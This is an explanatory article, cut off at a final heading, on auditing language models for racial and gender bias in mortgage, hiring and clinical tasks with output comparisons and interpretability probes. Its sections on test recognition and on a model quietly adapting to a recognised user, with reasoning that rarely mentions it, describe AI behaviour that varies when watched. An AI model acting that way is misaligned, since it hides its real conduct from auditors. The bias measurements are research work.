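# Probing a Model's Internal Computations to Audit How It Treats Different Groups

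## What an internal audit of group treatment examines

People have begun to use large language models to help sort mortgage applications, CVs and patient notes. A model used this way may treat people differently by race, gender, age or another group attribute. An output audit looks for this by comparing the model's answers for different groups. In an internal audit, the auditor reads the numbers the model computes as it turns the text into an answer, and sometimes changes them to see whether the answer changes too. Internal audits use techniques from interpretability research, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. These techniques rely on a fairly exact account of how a model processes text.

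### One application under two names

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) tests several open models on mortgage applications. Each prompt gives the model the role of an expert underwriter and lists a name, a credit-score band, an income, the loan requested, the loan as a share of the property's value, and a county. The model must answer with a single letter, A to approve or B to deny. If two copies of an application differ only in the name, with Emily on one and Lakisha on the other, they form a matched pair. Americans tend to associate these names with White and Black women respectively.

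The model is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a long list of numbers) for each one. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each token position that every later step adds to. These steps are grouped into layers. Google's Gemma-3-12B, the main model in the mortgage experiment, has 48 layers.

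Each layer has two kinds of component, attention heads and neurons, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail. An attention head moves information between positions. It gives weights to the current position and the earlier ones, gathers information from them in those proportions, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. The neurons, which are in the layer's MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, work on one position at a time. Each neuron responds to some pattern in the stream and adds its own fixed output vector, scaled by the strength of its response. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Golgoon, Filom and Kannan, 2024), a study from the lender Discover Financial Services, compares the residual stream to a communication channel that all these components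 share.

The two copies of the application are identical up to the name. In a model of this type, activations at each token depend only on that token and earlier ones, so the activations before the name are identical too. They first differ at the name. The tokens after it (the credit score, the income, the closing instruction) are again the same in both copies, so any difference in their activations must have come through attention heads. By the last token, where the model has to produce its A or B, heads in successive layers could have gathered information from the whole application, which is why Tripathy and Buckmann took their readings there.

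After the final layer, the model converts the last vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. Tripathy and Buckmann blocked every token except A and B, so the one with the higher logit decided the application. Because the contributions of heads and neurons are added together, an auditor can split a logit into the amounts that individual components contribute directly, after accounting for a final rescaling step.

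Lenders do not normally let a language model decide alone. Cook and Kazinnik (2025) acknowledge this in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, but they defend having the model decide alone in their mortgage experiments as a baseline that shows what could go wrong without oversight.

### Measuring a difference between groups

An auditor can learn little from one pair of applications, because group-level behaviour is a pattern across many. The simplest measure of it is the difference in approval rates, which is the share of applications approved in one group minus the share approved in the other.

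A finer measure is the decision margin, the logit of "approve" minus the logit of "deny". A positive margin means approval, and its size shows how far the application is from the line between approval and denial. The margin also determines the ratio of the two probabilities. At a margin of 2.4, approval is about eleven times as probable as denial, and at 0.6 it is not quite twice as probable.

An invented example with four applicants, each processed under both names, shows how the two measures can disagree.

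| Applicant | Margin as Emily | Margin as Lakisha | Decision under both names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.0 | +1.2 | approve |
| 2 | +2.4 | +0.6 | approve |
| 3 | −1.0 | −2.6 | deny |
| 4 | −2.0 | −3.6 | deny |
| Average | +0.6 | −1.1 | 50% approved |

The approval rates are equal, and no applicant's decision depends on the name, but every margin is lower for Lakisha, by 1.7 on average. This gap can change decisions if the lender changes how it uses the model. If the lender approves only applicants with a margin above 1, Emily still gets two approvals out of four, but Lakisha gets one. If the model instead draws its answer at random according to the probabilities, as chatbots commonly do, Applicant 2 has a 92% chance of approval as Emily and a 65% chance as Lakisha.

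A third measure is whether equally qualified applicants receive the same decision. Cook and Kazinnik count a model as socially unbiased if it gives identical responses to identical "hard" inputs, such as a credit score, regardless of what the text indicates about the applicant's group. Equal approval rates do not guarantee this. If ten applicants are rejected only when named Lakisha and ten others are approved only when named Lakisha, the approval rates match even though the name changed twenty decisions.

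Real applicants do not come in matched copies, so auditors of live systems must compare groups statistically. Equal acceptance rates, known as demographic parity, are a poor test. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, point out that a lender could pass it by accepting qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, so long as the percentages match. They instead propose equal opportunity, which requires that, among people who would repay, the same share of each group gets the loan. But a lender seldom learns which of the people it turned down would have repaid. *Classification*, a chapter in the textbook on fairness and machine learning by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, describes a looser version of demographic parity, which requires equal acceptance rates only among people with the same value of a chosen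 qualification. The result depends on that choice, because an employer who discriminates by demanding needless degrees will look fair if the audit compares only people with the same degree.

Hardt and colleagues also prove that two systems can have the same joint statistics of group, true outcome and decision even when group membership enters their decisions in quite different ways. No test based only on those statistics can tell such systems apart. Matched pairs solve part of the problem because auditors change an input and observe the result. With internal methods, auditors can also change the steps between the input and the decision.

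### Labels and proxies

A text can state a group attribute or contain a proxy, which is an input that correlates with the attribute without stating it. Names are the best-known proxy, and Cook and Kazinnik add the applicant's college and zip code. For chatbots, *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares explicit descriptions of the user with first names, dialect and earlier conversations.

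Hardt and colleagues reject "fairness through unawareness", the idea of preventing group bias by deleting the group label, because a model can predict the attribute from other inputs. Each input may be a weak predictor on its own. *Classification* gives the example of visits to a single website, which may correlate only slightly with being female. A whole browsing history contains many such correlations, and together they can identify gender quite accurately. A classifier trained without the label can then infer it from the remaining inputs and learn essentially the same function as one trained with it.

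Proxies vary widely in how clearly they reveal a person's group. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) tested how well four models could guess a job candidate's race. From the honorific and name alone, they identified Arab candidates in 93.5% of answers but Black candidates in only 45.8%. From the full record, which also included affiliations and language skills, they identified both groups almost every time. If an auditor signals race by name alone, the model may often miss the signal, so finding no gap would be weak evidence that it treats the groups equally.

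Removing names from CVs does not remove other cues to a candidate's background. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote 620 versions of de-identified CVs. All had the same line about languages and differed only in a closing section on things like community work and interests. When asked for each candidate's background, the models recovered the intended one in 75.7% of cases on average. They always succeeded with the most explicit cues, but with the faintest their success rate ranged from 8.6% to 69%, depending on the model. An employer can blank out a name field by rule, but removing these other cues means deleting part of the CV.

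A model may also represent explicit labels and proxies differently. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) compared clinical notes that stated the patient's race with notes that only implied it, for example by mentioning a Spanish interpreter. The model's internal patterns for the two kinds of note only partly overlapped. The patterns for stated race were associated with words for the groups themselves, while those for implied race were associated with countries and regions. For White patients, the implied pattern was associated with Russia, because Russian was the most frequent language among the White patients in those notes. An auditor who searches only for the pattern linked to the explicit label could miss how a language or a postcode affects the decision.

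### Encoded, used, and different in outcome

An audit can test whether a model encodes a group attribute, whether it uses that attribute, and whether outcomes differ between groups. The attribute is encoded if someone could predict it from the model's activations, and it is used if changing it inside the model changes the output. These questions are easy to confuse, but a positive answer to one does not settle the others.

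Chen and Xiao's CVs show that a model can carry information about a candidate's background without scoring the candidate much differently. They asked the models to name each candidate's background instead of reading the models' activations, but a model can't name a background unless its activations carry that information. When the same models screened the CVs for a job, the scores of minority and Anglo versions differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100. The shortlisting result is weaker evidence of equal treatment because most of the models shortlisted every candidate, so their decisions couldn't show a gap.

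A model can also use an attribute and still produce equal outcomes. For example, one attention head might lower the margin by 0.5 for Black-associated names while another raises it by 0.5. The decisions would stay the same until further training or a change of prompt disturbed one of the two heads. The mortgage experiment resembles this case. Approval rates under the two sets of names were almost identical, yet adding a greatly magnified copy of the internal difference between them overturned most approvals at some layers. It is harder to tell how much about an ordinary run can be inferred from such a large change.

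Differing outcomes alone do not show what the model responded to. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) presented each of 8,373 real mortgage applications to four models twice, once with figures for a neighbourhood with a high minority share and once with figures for a mostly White one. The prompts never mentioned the applicant's race. Three of the models denied the first version more often, by up to 20.6 percentage points, while the fourth showed almost no gap. But the versions also differed in the neighbourhood's income relative to the metropolitan area, which the researchers could match only approximately. The denial rates are therefore consistent with the models inferring the applicant's race, treating the minority share simply as a risk statistic, or reacting partly to the income figure.

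### Reading activations and changing them

Four methods do most of the work in internal audits.

To probe a model, an auditor collects its activations at a given layer and position on many applications, labels each application with the applicant's group, and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the group from the activations. If the probe also succeeds on applications it wasn't trained on, the model encodes the group at that layer and position. Ferrando and colleagues warn, however, that an accurate probe is not evidence that the model uses this information.

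Activation patching copies an activation from the run with one name into the same place in the run with the other. If this moves the margin towards the first run's, the activation at that place carries information that the decision depends on.

In steering, the auditor adds a vector to the model's activations while it runs. The vector might be the average difference between activations for Black-associated and White-associated names. The auditor counts how many decisions flip, and in which direction, as they increase the vector's size.

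Ablation removes the output of a head or neuron, or a single direction within the activations. If the model's decisions stay the same, they did not depend on the removed part, unless other parts compensated for it, which Ferrando and colleagues note can happen.

The tests an auditor can run depend on their access to the model. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish black-box access, where the auditor sees only outputs, from grey-box access to some internal information and white-box access to everything, including the weights (the learned numbers that define the model). Black-box access is enough to measure approval rates. Measuring margins requires the probabilities of the two answers, which only some providers release. Probing requires activations, so someone who holds the weights must run the model and provide the activations.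 For patching, steering and ablation, the auditor must overwrite activations during a run, which requires either the weights or a service that makes the changes on request. Casper and colleagues call such a service "de facto white-box" access, since the auditor can run any test but cannot copy the model.

Few companies offer internal access to their proprietary models, and internal audits have mostly used models with downloadable weights. Cook and Kazinnik based their choice of model partly on this access, which ruled out ChatGPT and Claude. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should still be the minimum for any audit, because the results of testing outputs are bound to match how the system behaves in practice. A finding about activations needs a further argument to show that it affects actual loan decisions.

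## What comparing outputs shows and what it misses

The simplest way to audit a decision-maker is to change only the signal of group membership and compare the decisions. Social scientists used this method on employers long before anyone tried it on a language model.

### From job adverts to prompts

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, sent 4,870 fictitious CVs in response to newspaper job adverts in Boston and Chicago. Most employers received four different CVs, a stronger pair and a weaker pair. The researchers randomly gave one CV in each pair a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black name, so the two groups of CVs were equally good on average. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White names and 6.45% of those with Black names. An applicant with a Black name would have needed about eight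 more years of experience to make up the difference.

If a language model keeps no memory between requests, an auditor can give it the same CV twice and change only the name, so each CV serves as its own comparison. An employer would notice two identical CVs, so audits of employers rely on random assignment to make different CVs comparable.

Comparing outputs measures only how the changed signal affects the tested model's answers to the tested prompts. Bertrand and Mullainathan noted a similar limit in their own study. They varied names, not race, and some employers may not have noticed a name or connected it with a group. Their results also did not represent Black applicants with less distinctive names.

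The cue used to signal a user's group can even reverse which group a model appears to favour. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* reports a test of three models on 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. The researchers measured how each cue shifted a model's answers from prompt to prompt. These shifts had a correlation of about 0.98 between Black and White users signalled in the same way, but only about 0.66 between different ways of signalling the same group. For legal advice from GPT-5.2, some cues produced more favourable answers for Black users and others for White users, so an auditor who tried only one cue would have reported only one direction.

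Averages also hide individual decisions. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) had each of 14 models screen 24,024 matched pairs of CVs. GPT-3.5, from 2023, called back applicants with White names 2.12 percentage points more often. Each later model either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, with the largest gap, 3.01 points, in Llama-3.1-8B. But Llama-3.1-8B treated the two CVs differently in 3,643 pairs, about 15% of the total. The 3.01-point gap implies that about 2,180 of those pairs favoured the Black name and 1,460 the White one. Some of these differences may have nothing to do with race, since swapping one White name for another could also change a borderline decision. An auditor would need to test such swaps too.

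### Mortgages: approvals, interest rates and reasons

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024), an early lending audit, created versions of 1,000 real mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's stated race (two options) and credit score (three options). OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for otherwise identical White ones, and recommended interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. The approval gap was as large as the effect of lowering a White applicant's credit score by about 120 points.

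Weaker signals of race had smaller effects. When the researchers replaced the stated race with a name, the gaps shrank to 1.3 points in approvals and 0.10 points in interest rates. When they instead named a city with a large or small Black population, the interest rate gap was 0.06 points and approvals did not differ significantly.

The gap was also larger for applicants with lower credit scores. It was 13.3 points for those one standard deviation below average, while the same statistical model implies a gap of only 3.7 points for those one standard deviation above. An audit that used only strong applications would have missed most of the gap.

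The researchers ran the stated-race test on eight models available in April 2024, and all eight recommended higher rates for Black applicants. Two of them, both Llama 3 models, approved at least 99% of all applications, so their approvals could barely differ by race. Claude 3 Opus gave a usable answer to nearly every prompt about a White applicant but to only 74% of those about a Black applicant, even with up to ten attempts. An auditor who discards refusals would miss that difference.

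When Bowen and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias", the approval gap disappeared and the interest-rate gap fell by about 60%, to 0.14 points. Telling it to comply with fair lending law removed only about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the rate gap.

More recent results give less reason to rely on such instructions. Agarwal and colleagues, whose paired neighbourhood descriptions appeared in the previous section, ran every application under four prompts, for a total of 267,936 evaluations. One prompt had no instruction about bias. The other three told the model to obey the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, to ignore the neighbourhood's demographics, or to act as a fair-lending examiner. The table gives the average gap in denial rates in percentage points. Positive numbers mean more denials for the high-minority neighbourhood.

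| Instruction about bias | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-Open-Finance-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 8.8 | 4.1 | 0.6 |
| Obey the Act | 10.3 | 9.2 | 6.8 | 0.7 |
| Ignore demographics | 5.6 | 8.2 | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| Act as examiner | 14.1 | 9.7 | 3.8 | 1.8 |

No instruction reduced the gap in all four models, and the examiner role increased it in three. Several differences might explain the contrast with GPT-4 Turbo. These models are much smaller, and the signal was a neighbourhood statistic instead of a stated race. The researchers also used a chat format that the three general-purpose models had not been trained on, which might have weakened the effect of the instructions.

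The levels may not carry over to ordinary lending either. Real lenders had denied every application in the sample, and the public records lacked credit scores. With so little financial information, the models may have given the neighbourhood more weight than they would with a complete file.

Mistral-7B would pass this audit on approvals alone, but it treated the neighbourhoods differently when giving reasons for denials. The models had to choose reasons for each denial from nine standard codes. Among New York applications that Mistral-7B denied in both versions, it gave an average of 3.47 reasons when the neighbourhood was largely Hispanic and 2.56 when it was largely White. It cited "Other" in 51.3% of the denials for largely Hispanic neighbourhoods and 7.7% of those for largely White ones. An applicant can't correct or dispute "Other", and US rules require lenders to give specific reasons.

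Llama-Open-Finance-8B cited credit history as a reason more often for high-minority neighbourhoods in seven of the 15 combinations of state and group, although the prompts contained no credit history. When told to ignore demographics, Llama-3.1-8B began to do the same in ten combinations, even though its gap in denials halved.

These codes are outputs like any other and don't directly show how the model decided. The required format put the decision on the first line and the reasons on the second. Because this kind of model computes each token only from earlier ones, the reasons could not have influenced the decision. They are evidence of unequal treatment in their own right, since applicants receive them, but they are weak evidence of what produced the denial.

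### When an audit finds no gap

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, investigated whether the form of the question could explain why earlier audits disagreed. A benchmark on charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage.

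The researchers sent the models 40,726 requests, using either applications that differed only in the name or groups of applications designed to cancel out other differences. The models rated applicants from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four applicants at once. For each combination of the three fields and three formats, the researchers compared Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with White ones, and women with men. That makes 36 comparisons, and one or two would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. After the researchers corrected for this, none was significant. In hiring, the shortlisting rates for Black and White applicants differed by 0.2 percentage points, which was within the margin of error.

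An audit can also miss a disparity because it is too insensitive. To check for this, Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial disparities of known size in the triage rankings. They estimated the 0.50 disparity at 0.48 and the 0.25 disparity at 0.19. Their estimates for disparities of 0.10 and 0.05 were close to the planted sizes but too uncertain to rule out zero. In the hiring rankings, after collecting more data, they could rule out a penalty for Black applicants as large as the biggest ranking penalty in the charity benchmark, but they could not rule out one that large in lending or triage.

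The result is good evidence against large effects of names on these models. It does not conflict with the gaps that Agarwal and colleagues found in smaller models when they stated a neighbourhood's minority share. Names are a weak signal of group, and Vohra and Ravikiran did not measure how well their models linked the names to groups. As the previous section described, models can be poor at identifying Black candidates from a name alone.

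Features of the audit itself had effects of similar size. Applicants listed first ranked 0.11 positions better on average. In standardised units, this effect was about twice the largest demographic effect on rankings, although the data were insufficient to determine which was truly larger. If an auditor always lists the White applicant first, a preference for the first position will look like racial bias.

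When the researchers compared the same applications, changing the wording of the instructions had an effect of 0.01 points on the ratings of Black applicants. The change had at first seemed to lower those ratings by 0.32 points, because the researchers' schedule for that part of the experiment had attached Black names to weaker applications, a flaw that matched pairs are meant to prevent.

A model might also behave better when its input looks like a test. In their most transparent design, Vohra and Ravikiran presented one application four times under names from different groups, and the models gave all four applicants the same rank. In separate sessions, the researchers showed the models these requests and asked what the purpose had been. The models chose "a test of fairness or demographic bias" every time when given a list of options, and described the purpose that way in 89% of cases without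 one.

The models gave equal ranks just as consistently when the four copies differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties are not good evidence that they were concealing a preference. The instructions allowed ties, and a tie is a sensible answer when the applications are otherwise identical. Such a design therefore reveals little about bias in either direction.

In a disguised version, the applicants differed in quality, and each group appeared equally often at every quality level and position. The models chose the fairness-test option for 70% of these requests, but also for 74% of similar requests that contained no demographic comparison, so the list of options was prompting the answer. Without the list, they described only 2% of the disguised requests as bias tests, and none of the requests about a single applicant. Recognition of the test is therefore unlikely to explain why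 those formats showed no gap. A model's activations may still reflect recognition that does not appear in its later answers.

### What the outputs leave open

A model can adapt to a person without saying so. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues showed Claude models 280 user identities, using an email address and a short profile, then set tasks where the identity was irrelevant. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 reported 5 percentage points less confidence that it would do what it had just said. It also treated her borderline requests as suspicious less often. Yet a second model that read the available reasoning found explicit mention of a recognisable user in only 0.84% of trials.

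These effects came mostly from individual fame and employer, so they are not evidence of bias between demographic groups. But they show that ordinary audits can miss behaviour that real identities trigger, because invented names may not trigger it and the model's written reasoning may not reveal it. Later sections describe some hiring and clinical experiments in which the written reasoning also leaves out race.

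An output audit covers only the inputs it tests. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) shows that choosing those inputs carefully can greatly reduce the number needed. Its method repeatedly picks the texts that would most narrow the range of possible group gaps. On a hate-speech classifier, it estimated the gap in accuracy to within 0.02 using 144 queries, while ordinary sampling by group needed 5,956. But the estimate applies only to the pool of texts from which the method selects. If a lender later adds a field to its application form, changes the instructions or replaces the model, the estimate no longer applies, and the mortgage results show how much such changes can matter.

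The cause of a gap is harder to establish. An auditor of the neighbourhood experiment could vary the minority share and the income figure separately to find out which one changes the decision. If the minority share does, outputs alone may still not show whether the model infers race from it or uses it as a risk statistic. Both could produce the same denials on every file in the audit but different decisions on a new kind of file. Agarwal and colleagues suggest training probes on the models' activations to investigate the association.

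Effects can also cancel out. If a name helps some applicants and harms others, the auditor can find this by counting the pairs in which the decision changed, as with Llama-3.1-8B. But when the effects of components cancel within a single application, like those of the two attention heads in the previous section's example, even the margin stays the same, and comparing outputs on those files can't reveal them. A mortgage experiment described below raises this possibility.

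A strong reply is that applicants are affected only by a model's outputs, such as the approval, the interest rate and the stated reason. If a model encodes race at every layer but treats matched applicants identically, no one has lost a loan because of it. Denying one group more often harms the people in it, whether or not anyone can locate the cause. On this view, no internal finding can replace a test of outcomes, and an internal difference that never affects an output should matter little to a regulator.

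The reply is right about which result has priority, but outcomes in an audit can still differ from outcomes in later use. An auditor tests a sample of prompts, and the lender's next thousand applicants may differ from that sample in credit score, in how their files reveal their group, or in what else the files contain. Internal evidence could help identify which of those differences are likely to matter, and the auditor would then have to test them on actual decisions.

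## Reading group membership from activations

An auditor usually starts by training a probe to find out whether a model encodes a group attribute. Training the probe is easy, and most of the work goes into choosing the data and ruling out uninteresting reasons for a high score.

### Building a probe

The auditor first picks an attribute and collects inputs labelled with it. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) used hospital notes and asked Meta's Llama-3.1-8B to summarise each patient's stay. They took the patient's race from the hospital's records and kept that field out of the prompt. For the probe, they drew equal numbers of notes from patients recorded as White, Black, Hispanic, Asian and "other", so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Without this balance, accuracy can mislead. If nine patients in ten were White, a probe that always answered "White"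 would be 90% accurate without using the activations at all.

The auditor must also decide where in the model to read activations. A model with 48 layers produces 24,000 residual-stream vectors for a 500-token file, and a probe usually takes one vector per file, such as the vector at the last token or an average over all tokens. Liu and colleagues found that a linear probe identified recorded race about 23% of the time from the last token and 32% from the average. The average includes activations at words that hint at a patient's background, while the last token's vector contains only information that attention heads have moved there. For an audit of decisions, the last token is usually more relevant, as in the mortgage experiment.

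Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, give the standard formula for a linear probe. It turns an activation vector *h* into a probability for each group:

*p* = softmax(*Ah* + *b*)

The matrix *A* has one row of weights per group. To score a group, the probe multiplies each number in *h* by the matching weight, adds up the products, and adds that group's constant from *b*. The softmax then turns these scores into probabilities. Training adjusts *A* and *b* to raise the probability the probe assigns to each applicant's recorded group, and leaves the audited model unchanged. With two groups, one row of weights *w* and one constant *b* are enough. The probe predicts one group if *w·h* + *b* is positive and the other if it is negative.

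The auditor then tests the probe on people who were absent from its training data. Splitting the files at random doesn't guarantee this, because one patient's notes can end up in both the training and test sets. The probe may then rely on an unusual illness that identifies the patient, so Liu and colleagues kept each patient's notes in the same set. Similarly, for artificial prompts, Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, put pairs such as "man" and "woman" into 340 sentence contexts and kept all the sentences from one context on the same side of the split. With loan files, the auditor should also keep some names out of the training data. Otherwise the probe can learn that "Lakisha" goes with one label even if the model itself doesn't associate the name with any group.

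Finally, the auditor repeats these steps at every layer. Hai and Li probed each layer of two small, older models, GPT-2 Small and BERT, using data in which only some sentences mentioned a group. The probes never scored highest at the last layer, and in five of eight combinations of model and attribute they scored highest at the first or second. Their explanation is that the evidence consists of particular words, which early layers represent most directly. A score that peaks early may therefore reflect little more than the wording of the input.

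### Why one model can score 1.00 and 0.70

Hai and Li probed six models for gender, race, religion and age. They measured the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe gives a random member of one group a higher score than a random member of the other. Guessing gives 0.5. When every sentence contained an explicit marker such as "Black person", the AUC rounded to 1.000 in all 24 combinations of model and attribute. When only 30% of the sentences had a marker and the rest had random labels, it fell to between 0.67 and 0.73.

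The models were the same in both tests, and most of the fall comes from sentences without a marker. If we draw one sentence from each group, the probability that neither has a marker is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and even a perfect probe can rank those pairs no better than chance. It can rank the other 51% correctly, provided that unmarked sentences score between the two groups' marked sentences. The best possible AUC is therefore 0.51 + 0.49/2, or about 0.755.

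So a perfect score on matched pairs mainly confirms that the two texts contain different words, which the auditor already knew. A score near 0.5 can be just as uninformative. Hai and Li calculate that with 300 texts, the best probe has less than an even chance of detecting the group unless at least 5 or 6% of them contain a marker. Below that level, the auditor can report only that the test was too weak.

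### The difference between two averages

A simpler method requires no training. The auditor averages the activations of each group, subtracts one average from the other, and scores a new applicant by how far their activation lies along that difference. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) used this method to detect whether a prompt looked like a test or ordinary use, with a separate direction for each of a model's 80 layers. It also tested random directions, and classifiers that saw only the prompt's length or special tokens, to check that its probes were detecting something more. The same method works for matched pairs of names.

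The weakness of using the difference between the groups' average activations as a probe is that it ignores how activations vary within a group. Suppose incomes vary widely in both groups but are slightly lower on average in one. The difference vector will then have an income component, and variation in individual incomes will affect scores much more than the small gap between the groups. A trained probe can learn to discount income. Hai and Li show that if the two groups' activations have bell-shaped distributions of the same shape, the best direction is Σ⁻¹*d*, where *d* is the difference of averages and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records the variation within a group. In their simulations, a probe fixed to the plain difference direction got worse much faster than a trained one as that direction overlapped more with an unrelated source of variation. The plain difference remains popular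 partly because auditors can also use it for steering.

### Testing a 90% result

Suppose an auditor trains a linear probe on activations from loan files, half of them from Black applicants and half from White ones, and runs two comparisons. The numbers are invented.

| What the classifier predicts | What it sees | Accuracy on new applicants |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant's group | Activations | 90% |
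| A random group assigned to each surname | Activations | 72% |
| The applicant's group | Postcode only | 86% |

The random labels show how much a probe could achieve by memorising. Hewitt and Liang call this comparison a control task. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, such as noun or verb, and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. A language model cannot encode labels invented after its training, so a probe can predict them only by recognising words and memorising their labels. On activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe that was a larger neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The gap between the two scores, called selectivity, was 26.0 points for the linear probe and only 4.5 for the larger one. The larger probe's high accuracy is weaker evidence of what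 ELMo encodes, because it could have come almost entirely from memorising.

The loan probe is 90% accurate on the real labels and 72% accurate on the random ones, so its selectivity is 18 points. It can score 72% on random labels by memorising surnames, because many surnames occur in both the training and the test files. Its 90% accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that the activations separate applicants by race. But the probe may not have memorised surnames when trained on the real labels, so more than 18 points of its accuracy may reflect race.

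*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) also objects that the two tasks differ, because "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but always has the same label in a control task. Likewise, both Black and White applicants may be called Williams, while the random labels put every Williams in one group. A cleaner test uses only surnames that the probe didn't see in training. Memorising surnames then doesn't help, so the random-label score should fall to about 50%, and any accuracy the real probe retains above that needs another explanation.

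*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) takes into account how hard it is for a probe to reach its accuracy. It measures how many bits it would take to send the group labels of, say, 1,000 applicants to someone who already has their activations. Without a probe, each label takes one bit. In the "online" version, the sender transmits a first batch at one bit per label, and both sides train the same probe on it. The sender then uses the probe's predictions to compress the next batch, both sides retrain, and so on. A label to which the probe gave probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits, so labels that the probe predicts correctly and confidently take very few bits.

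Two probes with the same final accuracy can require different numbers of bits to send the labels. If a probe reaches a well-calibrated 90% after 50 applicants, the labels take about 500 bits. If it needs 500 applicants to get there, they take about 730. In Voita and Titov's experiment on ELMo's lowest layer, the probe was more accurate on random part-of-speech labels (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the random labels had a longer description length, taking 302 kilobits to send compared with 173 for the real ones.

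A probe can beat random labels by picking up something correlated with the target property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the target property itself, but that would go too far for the loan probe, because a probe that extracted only the postcode would also beat random labels. The postcode-only classifier tests this possibility, and it scores 86%, four points below the probe. This removes most of the support for the claim that the model has inferred race from the file as a whole, since its activations may only encode the postcode.

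Even the probe's four-point advantage may be due to chance. In a test of 200 applicants, four points is eight people. If the two classifiers disagreed about 20 applicants and the probe was right about 14 of them, equally accurate classifiers would produce a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time. With 1,000 applicants and a split of 70 to 30, the advantage would still be four points but would be unlikely to be due to chance.

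The auditor can test the postcode explanation more directly by shuffling the group labels among applicants who share a postcode. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this design to test a different shortcut, the position of an activation in a chain of reasoning. The shuffle keeps the link between group label and postcode but breaks the label's link with everything else. A probe trained and tested on the shuffled labels should therefore score at most about 86%, and the amount by which the real probe exceeds that probe's score shows how well the activations distinguish Black and White applicants from the same postcode.

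### Separating a group from what correlates with it

Researchers have long known that probes pick up features correlated with the target concept. Belinkov (2021) reviewed the method's shortcomings in *Probing Classifiers*. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reported that trained probes gave some weight to other features even in a set-up designed to favour the target concept.

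Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, shows why a probe's accuracy cannot reveal whether its output mixes group membership with a correlated property. Let *T* be 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, and let *N* be 1 for people with the correlated property, such as living in a certain postcode, and 0 for everyone else. One probe outputs *T* and another outputs *T* + 0.5*N*. Both separate the groups perfectly, because even on the second probe everyone in the group scores at least 1 and everyone else at most 0.5. But only the second probe's score changes when someone moves into or out of the postcode.

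Klein tested real probes that predicted occupation from biographies of surgeons and nurses. Gender was correlated with occupation in the training data, where 90% of the surgeons were men and 90% of the nurses were women, close to the proportions in the original biographies. On Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, 65 of 70 probes were statistically as accurate as the best one. Klein then changed only the gendered words and first names in each biography. This moved the occupation score by 9% of the distance between surgeons and nurses for the least affected of the 65 probes, and by 42% for the most affected.

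Balanced training data removed most of the problem. When men made up half of each occupation, the same edits shifted the most accurate probes' scores by at most 8% on average. A loan auditor could similarly sample equal numbers of Black and White applicants within each postcode.

If too few postcodes are mixed enough for that, Klein's results suggest choosing the probe that does best on people who don't fit the pattern, such as female surgeons and male nurses. When the candidates included probes from which Klein had removed the gender direction, this rule cut the shift on Qwen from 22% to 3% and lowered AUC by 0.002. Both remedies protect only against correlates that the auditor has thought of.

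A classifier trained on all the words in a file can pick up many proxies together. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) applied one to anonymised German CVs written by language models, with gendered wording neutralised. The classifier recovered ethnicity poorly but gender well. It predicted gender with 67% accuracy even on CVs from Qwen 8B, where the signal was weaker. A probe that reached 67% on activations from those CVs would show nothing beyond what can already be predicted from the words.

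The model computes its activations from the applicant's file and can add only associations from its own training. A words-only classifier gets no information from a name that is missing from its training files, but a probe may still link that name to the right group if the model learned the association elsewhere. Testing both on such names is therefore the best way to find a difference between them.

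### Searching many locations

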